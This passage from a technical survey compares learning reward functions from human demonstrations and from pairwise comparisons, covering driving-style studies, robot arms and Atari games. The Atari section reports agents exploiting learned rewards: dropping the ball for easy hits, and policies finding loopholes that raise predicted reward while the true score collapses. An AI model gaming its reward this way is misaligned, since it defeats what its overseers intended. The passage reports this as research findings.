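Random mistakes are manageable in both demonstrations and comparisons. Coates and colleagues combined several flights to recover the manoeuvre the pilot intended, and researchers can similarly ask several people to compare the same pair of clips. Consistent mistakes are harder to remove. A machine learns to brake late from a driver who always does so, and it learns to only appear to grasp an object from a judge who can't see depth.

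Demonstrators have one advantage in that they can discover some of their errors by attempting the task. A person steering the gripper using the same camera view might also have misjudged the depth, but they would have seen the object stay on the table when they tried to lift it.

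## Driving styles learned from comparisons

Nearly everyone with a licence can demonstrate driving, but the demonstration may not show what the person wants. A driver can finish every trip safely and still not drive the way they would like to be driven.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that generates its own comparison questions and learns a driving reward from the answers. In her dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh gives two reasons for using comparisons even though drivers are easy to find. People can show a car only how they drive, not how they want it to drive. Comparisons can also cover dilemmas that rarely arise in ordinary driving, where every option is bad.

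### Designing the next question

The reward is a weighted sum of five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. The program keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after every answer.

Each question shows two drives in the same scenario, with the same starting positions and the same movements by the other car. Only the actions of the car being judged differ. The program generates the scenario and both drives using a known model of how the cars move.

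Suppose that there are only two features, progress and the gap to other cars, and that four sets of weights are equally likely. In drive A the car overtakes closely, and in drive B it stays behind. Drive A totals 2 more on progress and 1 less on the gap, so its reward is higher than B's by 2w₁ − w₂. If the person picks A, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by

min(1, exp(2w₁ − w₂))

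If the person picks B, the sign inside the exponential flips.

| Weights (progress, gap) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability kept if the person picks A | Probability kept if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | 1.0 | 100% | 37% |
| (0.60, 0.80) | 0.4 | 100% | 67% |
| (0.28, 0.96) | −0.4 | 67% | 100% |
| (0.00, 1.00) | −1.0 | 37% | 100% |

If we draw all the possible weights as a disc, the line 2w₁ = w₂ cuts it in two, and the person's answer favours one side. The program lowers the probability of the weights on the other side instead of ruling them out, because people make mistakes.

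Either answer to this question removes 24 per cent of the total probability. If drive A had made more progress and also kept a larger gap, all four sets of weights would predict that the person picks A, and that answer would remove nothing. The program scores each question by the smaller of the two amounts it could remove, which is 24 per cent for the first question and zero for the second. It then adjusts the starting positions and the actions to make this score as high as it can.

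Choosing one question at a time in this way is nearly as good as planning the whole series in advance. The program needs at most about three times (ln 20) as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove at least 95 per cent as much probability. However, the proof does not account for errors in sampling the weights or searching for questions, and Sadigh makes no strict claim that the practical version converges.

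### Simulated users and real ones

Sadigh first tested the method on a simulated user that answered using the true weights. One rival method drew two plausible sets of weights at random and showed the best drive for each. Another picked questions from a ready-made collection. The score was the average cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 for a perfect match.

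The new method came closer to the true weights than either alternative (t = 122.4 and t = 35.4, both with p < 0.0001). These statistics show that the difference was consistent but do not measure its size. After 200 questions, the distribution was concentrated near the true weights on all five features.

Designing questions from scratch no longer helped when the program could ask about feature totals directly, without producing drives with those totals. Designing questions therefore seems to help by finding physically possible drives that isolate a trade-off.

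Real people answered ten questions each, and the program used their answers to personalise a reference distribution of weights. Each person then rated three drives on a seven-point scale: one best for the learned weights, one for slightly altered weights and one for heavily altered weights. People preferred the drive based on the learned weights.

Most participants also ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that people could use the method to personalise a car. Sadigh blames the limited features and the simulator. Ten answers may also be too few to move each person's weights far from a shared starting point.

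### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Teaching a car to copy its user's driving style assumes that the user wants it to drive that way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* They recruited 15 students with driving licences, 12 of them aged 18 to 24. In the first session, each participant drove a simulated 9.6-mile route on a large screen, using a steering wheel and pedals. The route included 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car.

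In a later session, the same people sat as passengers while the simulated car repeated some of these tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's. They rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out wobbles so that people wouldn't recognise their own recordings.

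The researchers measured style with a defensiveness score, which averaged quantities such as the distance to the car in front, braking distance and turning speed. Thirteen of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. But they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to theirs, while between 46 and 67 per cent misidentified the closest style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they took for their own, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One participant, watching their own lane change, said, "In this one I felt like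 we gave a lot of room".

The result is only suggestive. The statistical test used several choices from each person, so it rests on less independent evidence than the p-value implies. When the four tasks were tested separately, only two showed a significant difference: changing lanes in front of a fast-approaching car, and turning left after a red light. In the first task, the average preferred style was actually more aggressive than people's own. The simulator didn't move, which may have dulled people's sense of speed. Also, a choice among four styles can't show exactly what style a person would like best.

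### What this does to demonstrations

Comparisons are usually used when nobody can demonstrate the task, but these participants were competent drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver's behaviour reveals the reward function they want the machine to have. If people drive one way and want to be driven another, an algorithm could recover the reward behind their driving perfectly and still produce a car they like less. Recording more trips wouldn't remove this bias. Asking people whether the car should drive like them wouldn't either, since many would say yes and be wrong about how they drive.

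The finding casts doubt on everyday driving as evidence of what a passenger wants, but not on demonstrations in general. Basu and colleagues made their aggressive and defensive cars by demonstrating those styles, so a person can evidently produce a style on request. The difficulty is knowing which style to request. Recorded driving still shows how to merge, how hard a car can brake and what other drivers are likely to do. A pilot who demonstrates a flip is showing the manoeuvre that the helicopter should perform, so what the pilot does and what the pilot wants do not differ in the same way.

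Comparisons may not always give the right answer. Basu and colleagues gave people a passenger's view, but many comparison studies show two lines on an overhead diagram of a road, from which people may learn little about how late braking feels.

### Crashes, reversing and missing features

When a program chooses questions for the information they would provide, the questions can look absurd to a person. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a car repeatedly crashes into another car in one option, and leaves the road and reverses in the other.

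Volume removal, the scoring rule used by Sadigh and colleagues, also tends to favour extreme comparisons. Doubling both feature differences in the overtaking example would raise the probability removed by either answer from 24 to 35 per cent. A driver's choice between crashing and driving off the road reveals something about how they weigh the two, but very little about how they like to change lanes.

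Katz and colleagues therefore showed only drives that were the best available under some plausible set of weights. Their program picks two sets, w and w′, to maximise

p(w) × p(w′) + μ‖w − w′‖²

The first term favours weights that fit the answers so far, and the second favours pairs of weights that differ enough to produce visibly different drives. The parameter μ sets the balance between the two terms.

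A weighted sum of features can't represent a preference about something that none of the features measures, however many questions a person answers. To address this, Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written features and added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from each person's answers. The network's inputs were the car's position in the lane, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car.

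They tested this on 15 licensed drivers, who each answered 100 questions chosen by the program and then 75 standard ones. The extra feature improved predictions of the standard answers for 14 of the 15, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. For one driver, the learned feature peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and fell quickly on either side, whereas the hand-written heading feature declined gradually.

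This is good evidence that a short list of features misses something, but weaker evidence that the cars would drive better, because the accuracy test measured only prediction. A network trained on 70 answers per person could also learn a misleading pattern, as the networks in the spoon-feeding experiments did with far more answers.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships, such as a preference for a moderate gap over both a small and a large one. Someone still has to design the features, as Katz and colleagues point out.

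### Asking which feature mattered

Another remedy gets more out of each question. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two drives they preferred and also which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their model gives feature f a probability of

P(f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in feature f|)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

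In the overtaking example, the second question separates the weights (0.80, 0.60) from (0.60, 0.80), which picking drive A didn't do because both sets predicted that choice. Progress contributes 1.6 to the difference and the gap 0.6 under the first set, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 under the second. With β at 1, a person with the first set would name progress 73 per cent of the time, and a person with the second only 60 per cent.

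In simulations with seven driving features and up to 40 questions, the double questions led to more accurate weights and a smaller performance shortfall than comparisons alone, whether the simulated users were perfect or error-prone. The researchers then had ten people answer 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic scenes, these participants chose the drive learned from double questions over the one learned from comparisons alone 74 per cent of the time.

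The feature question also seemed to make the comparison easier. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated β for people's comparisons at 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, these values correspond to choosing correctly 69 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. This may be partly because the program with feature questions selected drives that differed in only a few ways.

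Letting people skip the feature question also helped. In one simulated case, it raised the probability the program assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the researchers also included skipping in the program's model of the user, the probability fell to 0.23. They suspect that the extra assumption interfered with how the program chose its questions.

The main limitation is that people must understand the features. "Distance to other cars" is easy to name, but the fifth feature in Katz and colleagues' system has no name, so it is hard to ask feature questions about learned features.

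Asking questions in batches saves time in learning driving styles too. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (2018) presents a method that needed only a few questions and little computing time in simulated robot tasks, and also uses it to learn the preferences of human users. But batching does not fix unrealistic drives or missing features.

### Different traffic and rare dangers

In the study by Basu, Yang and colleagues, the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred varied significantly across tasks (p = 0.010). This doesn't prove that their underlying weights changed, because a fixed reward function can produce cautious driving at a junction and brisk driving on an empty road. But a reward function learned only from comparisons of motorway lane changes is not a good basis for predicting what the same passenger wants at a left turn, particularly if its features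 leave out whatever makes the turn feel different.

Preferences may also depend on how much the judge trusts the car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) used pairs of clips in which a car either waits behind a slow vehicle or overtakes it. Both clips show legal driving on the same route for the same length of time. Someone who doubts that the car can return to its lane without swerving has reason to prefer waiting, even if they would overtake when driving themselves. Their answer then reflects both their goal and their estimate of the car's skill, but the standard choice formula attributes it entirely to the goal.

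Rare dangers are harder to deal with. A thousand pairs of five-second clips contain less than three hours of driving, and few drivers meet a serious hazard in that time. A program can construct hazards, as Sadigh proposed, but only the kinds its scenarios and features allow.

Sadigh's dissertation also shows that an error in a learned reward can be harmless in one situation and cause a crash in another. In its tests, an automated car used a learned reward to predict a human driver's actions. A second program searched for the most damaging actions the driver could take if their true reward differed from the learned one by no more than δ on any drive. The cars stayed safe during a lane change until δ reached 0.11, but at an intersection a δ of 0.025 was enough to violate the safety requirement.

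Comparisons can help estimate δ, because an answer that contradicts the learned reward reveals an error in it. From 100 comparisons, Sadigh obtained a bound of 0.1, with a stated confidence of 0.74. With that bound, the lane change would pass and the intersection would fail. A check of lane changes alone would therefore have approved a reward that was unsafe at the intersection.

### Driving planners tuned on preferences in 2025 and 2026

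Recent driving planners often use preferences to adjust a system that can already drive. The clearest industrial example is TrajHF, from researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how they first trained a planner to imitate up to six million samples of human driving, then adjusted it to drive more aggressively.

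To find suitable examples, they looked for moments when a human driver had taken over from the automated system, sorted into categories such as "too conservative". Annotation and spot checks produced 4,489 clips. The reward for a planned trajectory is

R = −0.5 × (average distance from the human trajectory) − 0.5 × (distance from it at the end)

so the planner earns more the more closely it matches what a person did. Despite the title, this is much nearer to learning from selected demonstrations than to learning from comparisons.

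Li and colleagues used comparisons at the evaluation stage because they found that distance from a human trajectory was a poor measure of style. A planner can overtake just as the human did but at a different speed. Five professional annotators judged pairs of trajectories without knowing which planner had produced them. They rated the adjusted planner at least as aggressive as the original, as intended, in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for ordinary imitation of the same clips. Ties count in favour of both planners, and the researchers had picked the 199 test clips because the original planner did badly on them, so the 75 per cent figure probably overstates the gain in ordinary traffic.

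Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, a project with Waymo, also began with a planner that imitated recorded driving. The planner proposes 12 trajectories, and a vision-language model looks at camera images and overhead drawings and picks the best. This gives 11 pairs, each matching the winner against one of the others. Training then adjusts the planner directly, without a separate reward network. The modelled probability of each choice is

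P = σ( β ln(π_w / π_w,old) − β ln(π_l / π_l,old) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), π_w and π_l are the planner's probabilities for the winning and losing trajectories, and "old" marks the planner before adjustment. If β is 1 and the planner doubles the winner's probability while halving the loser's, P rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

On held-out scenes that people had rated, the score based on those ratings rose by 11.9 per cent and the average position error fell by 10.0 per cent. The preferences came from a program, so the human ratings provided an independent check on them, which is a better test than using the same model to grade its own choices.

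Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, came closest to the original idea of asking a passenger. Their planner already has a model of the car and fixed safety limits, and comparisons between drives set only the parameters that determine its driving style. They found that tuning more than three parameters from comparisons alone took an impractical number of drives, many of which would have been uncomfortable for the passenger.

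They therefore built a "virtual decision-maker" from recordings of human driving and used it to answer a first round of questions. The method gives these answers less weight than the passenger's. In their formula, the probability of preferring one drive to another depends on the difference in appeal divided by a noise level. If the difference is 1 and the noise level is 0.5, the more appealing drive is preferred 92 per cent of the time. At a noise level of 5, it is preferred only 56 per cent of the time, so the passenger's answers can easily outweigh a contrary one from the virtual decision-maker. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding, because ordinary driving provides a sensible starting point without settling what the passenger wants. In simulation, the method found a preferred style faster and proposed fewer unsuitable ones.

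| Planner | Did it start from demonstrations? | Who supplied the preferences? | Where did the researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes, it imitated human driving | People, mostly through takeovers and example trajectories | On a benchmark and recorded scenes |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, it imitated human driving | A vision-language model | On recorded scenes with human ratings |
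| Theiner and colleagues | Partly, human driving guided the first questions | Passengers, by design, with help from a virtual judge | In simulation |

None of the three reports a road test. Other recent work relies even more on programs for its labels. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses rule-based scores to sort trajectories into good and bad examples, and also trains on the scores directly because preference training alone tended to be unstable. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to score driving, using labels from an automated process that includes a large vision-language model. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a model to judge which of two trajectories is better, partly on answers from GPT-5. Automated labels take little human effort, but a planner that satisfies them has matched a rule or another model's output, and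 may not suit a passenger.

*Drive As You Like* (2025) also trains a planner to drive in general before adjusting it to several driving strategies. A language model translates a passenger's request into one of these strategies. The evaluation used nuPlan, a standard planning benchmark. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) collected pairwise preferences about aggressive, timid and fast driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where crashes cause no physical harm.

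As of December 2026, no published work appears to show a full-size road vehicle or an aerobatic aircraft learning its behaviour from comparisons alone. Sadigh and colleagues learned a driving reward without demonstrations, but their cars were simulated and the planner already had a model of how they moved. The design by Theiner and colleagues looks like the most practical way to use this learning in a real car, since a passenger's answers can change how the car drives but can't switch off its safety limits.

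## Tests of both methods on the same tasks

Researchers have used demonstrations to help fly a real helicopter and comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, but these tasks are too different to show which kind of data is better. A fair test would use the same task and the same features for both methods, since a program that starts with the relevant features needs less data. It would also allow each method the same amount of human time, because one demonstration can take as long as dozens of comparisons. The test should measure how the trained policies behave, because a policy can still do the wrong thing, such as moving a spoon behind someone's head, when the learned reward fits its data almost perfectly.

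Researchers have mostly asked how much one kind of data adds to the other, so there is more evidence about combining the two than about choosing between them.

### A demonstration first, then comparisons

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a system called DemPref, which makes a first estimate of the reward from demonstrations and refines it with comparisons. Like the driving study by Sadigh and colleagues, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. If a demonstration has feature totals Φ, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights w by

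exp(β w · Φ)

where a smaller β means less trust in the demonstrator. It then asks comparison questions and updates the same distribution after every answer.

This hypothetical example uses the four sets of weights from the overtaking example. A driver demonstrates a drive with totals of 2 for progress and 1 for the gap to other cars. The driver then watches two drives and prefers the car that stays behind to the one that overtakes closely. With β at 1, the probabilities change as follows.

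| Weights (progress, gap) | At the start | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.60) | 25% | 38% | 21% |
| (0.60, 0.80) | 25% | 31% | 32% |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 25% | 19% | 29% |
| (0.00, 1.00) | 25% | 11% | 17% |

The demonstration favours progress, and the comparison shifts the estimate back towards favouring the gap. This would suit the people in Basu and colleagues' study, who drove more aggressively than they wanted to be driven.

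Palan and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users. On a driving task, one demonstration and 10 comparisons estimated the true weights as closely as 30 comparisons alone. Matching that combination took 35 comparisons for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching for a goal with a robot arm, so a single demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. The researchers measured the accuracy of the weights but not the behaviour they would produce. The demonstrations also came from a program that knew the true weights, so they were better than most people could give.

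Extra demonstrations didn't always help. On the reaching task, the program learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm than for the car or the lander. Several poor demonstrations increase the program's confidence in the wrong weights, which then have to be corrected through comparisons.

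One remedy is to include the demonstration in the questions. The program shows it beside two new trajectories, the person ranks all three, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next question. The researchers tried this with the best and the worst of 100 driving demonstrations. Matching 10 of these questions would have taken far more than 25 ordinary ones when they started from the worst demonstration, and about 20 when they started from the best. Some of the gain may come from the ranking itself rather than from including the demonstration.

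In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is at least as informative as the reverse order. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but a program can choose better questions once it has a demonstration to work from.

They also changed how the program chooses questions. The original rule, volume removal, favours questions whose answer the program can't predict. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it can give its highest score to a pair of identical clips. The new rule is

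value of a question = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty

with both measured in bits. Identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. A pair scores 1 − 0 = 1 if half of the plausible weights clearly favour one clip and half clearly favour the other. In tests on driving, throwing and reaching tasks, people found the new questions significantly easier to answer. The program can also stop asking when no remaining question is worth the person's time.

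### The robot that would not reach

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people, six of them with experience in robotics, to train a real robot arm with seven joints. The gripper had to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the robot once through inverse reinforcement learning, giving five demonstrations with a keyboard, and once through DemPref, giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because, in tests with a simulated user, both had produced estimates about equally close to the true weights.

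A standard algorithm then trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, and the participants watched the real robot perform the task in a new layout. They significantly preferred the DemPref robot's performance and would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). On a seven-point scale, they also rated the DemPref robot significantly higher for accomplishing the task. They didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, or 11 minutes in total.

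In many cases, the robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning didn't try to reach the goal. The learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and one of the new layouts placed the block closer to the arm. For example, if reaching the goal earns 5 points and moving the block raises the penalty for passing it from 3 points to 8, the best policy is to stay away.

DemPref's update formula may be partly to blame. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning compares a demonstration with all the other paths the person could have taken. DemPref's update leaves out this comparison, so it favours weights that match the demonstration's feature totals. If the arm spends most of its time far from the block, the update could then put a large weight on that distance, even if the person hardly thought about it. Palan and colleagues describe both this update and the rival system as Bayesian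 inverse reinforcement learning, so the rival may have had the same flaw. They expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have improved the rival's results.

The study is good evidence that a few comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations. The winning system used both kinds of data, so the study is not a test of comparisons alone. The demonstrators also struggled to control the arm, so the study provides little evidence about experts such as the helicopter pilot.

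### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested comparisons with and without demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine attempts at each of nine games. The policy first learned to copy these recordings, then trained on rewards from a network fitted to comparisons, much as in Christiano and colleagues' system. An extra term pulled the policy towards the expert's actions throughout training. In one version, the program also generated comparisons by pairing the expert's clips with the early policy's and marking the expert's as better.

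The table gives average scores with 6,800 comparisons, answered by a program with access to the game score. The fourth column is for the version with automatic comparisons.

| Game | Expert's recordings | Comparisons alone | Comparisons and demonstrations | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
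| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |

Demonstrations were essential in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in both games, so most early clips contain none and the judge has no reason to prefer one clip to another. With the expert's recordings, the policy can reach places where it scores. In Qbert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. In the games that benefited from demonstrations, a fifth of the recordings, typically a single attempt, was enough to improve results significantly.

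Ibarz and colleagues also counted human time, at 750 comparisons an hour. At that rate, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, while the recorded demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge last 20 minutes. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, not counting the time the expert had spent learning to play.

Adding comparisons to demonstrations also improved performance a lot. The combination beat pure copying in every game except Private Eye, where adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also generated its automatic comparisons. However, pure copying learned no reward function, so these results don't show how well inverse reinforcement learning would have done.

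In most games the combined method stayed far below the expert, but so did a policy trained on the true score, so much of the gap comes from the training algorithm. In Seaquest, however, training on the learned reward led to a far lower score than training on the true reward. Error-free comparisons don't show the size of a reward, so the reward network underestimated how much more the player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

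In some runs, contractors answered the questions. Their answers worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the policy became passive. These errors occurred even with good demonstrations.

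### When the reward stops changing

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward network from the best run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside a changing reward, even though a finished reward function should make the task easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply as the policy found loopholes, while the true score collapsed.

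When comparisons continued during training, the researchers saw only temporary exploitation, because the judge could mark down each new trick once it appeared often enough in the clips. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that its final reward function is right or could be reused to train another machine. Demonstrations did not prevent this exploitation either, since these networks came from runs that had used them.

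### When more comparisons make a robot worse

DemPref relies on a complete list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022) tested the effect of omitting one in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The task had three features: the robot arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each of 500 simulated users gave the robot one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons. DemPref learned well with all three features, but when one was missing, the robot's behaviour got worse as users answered more comparisons.

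This happens because the program has to fit every answer using only the features it has. For example, if it can't measure the distance from the ball, and the user prefers a clip in which the arm avoids the ball by moving higher, the program infers that the user prefers the arm to be higher. More answers of this kind increase its confidence in the wrong explanation.

Mehta and Losey's own method uses a neural network instead of a feature list. It makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and trains the network to score the original above the copies, using the Bradley-Terry formula. This treats the demonstration as the person's choice over each copy. The method did better than DemPref when DemPref's list was missing a feature, but worse when the list was complete. Incomplete lists are probably common in driving, judging by Katz and colleagues' study.

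The same researchers compared equal numbers of different kinds of input. On each of two tasks, simulated users gave a robot arm six demonstrations, six comparisons, six corrections in which they pushed the arm onto a better path, or two of each. The mixture produced the best results. Corrections alone beat demonstrations alone and comparisons alone, perhaps because the robot updated its reward after each correction but received all the demonstrations at once.

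They then had 15 people teach a real arm, five on each of three tasks. The mixture of all three kinds led to a significantly smaller performance shortfall than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with six demonstrations. As in Palan and colleagues' study, the better-performing method also used demonstrations.

### Ranked and failed demonstrations

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, put all the data into a single ordering. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above everything the learner does and failed demonstrations below it. It can also use rankings among the demonstrations. For each item i that beats others, the model gives the probability

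P(i) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + Σ exp(βRⱼ))

where the sum covers everything ranked below i. With only one item below, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The researchers tested different kinds of data on four simulated tasks. Programs generated all the comparisons and demonstrations. The failed demonstrations came from a policy trained to minimise the true reward. The table gives the average true reward over 16 runs. For DeepIRL, the standard inverse method, it gives the best of four settings.

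| Data | Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations alone, LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Good demonstrations alone, DeepIRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

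Learning from comparisons alone did clearly better than DeepIRL on Cheetah, clearly worse on Cliff Walking, and about equally well on the other two tasks. But with the same kind of demonstrations, LEOPARD scored 5,020 on Cheetah and DeepIRL scored 1,790, so the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of data.

On Cliff Walking, each step gives a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal, and an attempt lasts 250 steps. A score of −252 suggests that policies trained on comparisons learned to avoid the cliff but almost never reached the goal. The table overstates how well demonstrations worked on this task, because Brown and colleagues removed runs with very large losses as outliers, dropping three of the 16 LEOPARD runs with good demonstrations alone and none of those with comparisons alone.

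No mixture was best on every task. Mixing comparisons with good demonstrations did consistently well, but many of the differences are within the noise. Failed demonstrations seemed to help on Cliff Walking and hurt on Cheetah and Ant. They may have hurt because the mixtures shared a fixed budget, so failed demonstrations took the place of more useful data.

Using demonstrations and comparisons together throughout training worked far better than using them in sequence. When Brown and colleagues ran DeepIRL first and then refined its reward with comparisons, the best score on Cheetah was 1,540, compared with 5,650 for LEOPARD, which uses both throughout. They suggest that a reward network can lose what it learned from demonstrations once training moves on to comparisons.

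### One demonstration and 200 comparisons

A demonstration can also help to show which moment in a clip earned the preference. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance dₜ between each step of a clip and the most similar step of an expert's demonstration. They then give the step a weight of

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ)

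where the sum covers all the steps in the clip. The clip's score is the sum of its rewards multiplied by these weights. With τ at 0.7, three steps at distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 get weights of 74, 21 and 5 per cent. A preference therefore affects mainly the rewards of steps that resemble the expert's. This could go wrong if a person rejected a clip because of a fall, since a fall looks nothing like expert behaviour and would get little weight.

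Gao and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated robot-arm tasks from fixed recordings, with one demonstration and 200 comparisons. The table shows the success rates on four of the tasks. For the demonstration alone, it gives the better result from two methods, one that copied the expert and one that rewarded similarity to the expert.

| Task | One demonstration alone | 200 comparisons alone | Both |
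|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 17.6% | 2.0% | 41.2% |
| Sweeping | 54.4% | 23.2% | 74.8% |
| Opening a drawer | 72.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Pulling a lever | 15.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |

Across all eight tasks, success averaged 69 per cent when the program used both a demonstration and comparisons, and 42 per cent with standard learning from comparisons. A stronger method that used only comparisons reached 56 per cent and did slightly better than the combination on two tasks. Copying the demonstration first and then training on comparisons averaged 41 per cent, no better than the standard method, so the benefit of a demonstration depends heavily on how the program uses it.

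In a smaller test, experienced annotators supplied the 200 comparisons, but the demonstrations still came from a trained policy. The combined method closed the box in 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 19 per cent for *Preference Transformer*, which used comparisons alone.

### How fair the contests were

| Study | Did it test each kind of data alone? | Did it match human time? | What did it judge? |
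|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues, simulation | Only comparisons | No | Learned weights |
| Palan and colleagues, real robot | Only demonstrations | No, it matched accuracy in simulation | Behaviour |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Yes, but demonstrations only for copying | No, but it counted the hours | Behaviour |
| Mehta and Losey, six inputs | Yes | No, it matched the number of inputs | Behaviour |
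| Brown and colleagues | Yes | No | Behaviour |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | No | Behaviour |

None of these tests meets every condition. Those that tried each kind of data alone relied mainly or entirely on programs to supply the comparisons. Brown and colleagues came closest to testing comparisons directly against inverse reinforcement learning, but they chose the amount of each kind of data so that it would work moderately well on its own, so their scores can't show which kind makes better use of a person's time.

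### Why the two complement each other

Bıyık's dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), identifies the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation. The answer to a two-option question provides at most one bit, so finding the right one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions takes at least ten answers, even if every question is perfect. A demonstration gives an action for every moment of the task, so it can rule out most of those reward functions at once. It also shows the learner states that random movement might never reach.

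Demonstrations are weaker evidence than comparisons about fine trade-offs. A driver who keeps a gap of 20 metres may prefer 25, and a comparison between two drives that differ mainly in the gap tests this directly. The program can keep selecting comparisons where its estimate of the reward function is uncertain, whereas a demonstrator doesn't know what the program has yet to learn.

Learners trained with comparisons can also outperform the expert who gave the demonstrations. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, the expert lost at Pong by eight points on average, while the trained policies won by 19. Demonstrations become a hindrance once the learner has overtaken the expert. LEOPARD's assumption that a good demonstration beats everything the learner does is then false. In Enduro, pressure to imitate the expert lowered the score. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed this pressure, the Enduro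 score improved, but results in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse because the policy still needed the expert in those games.
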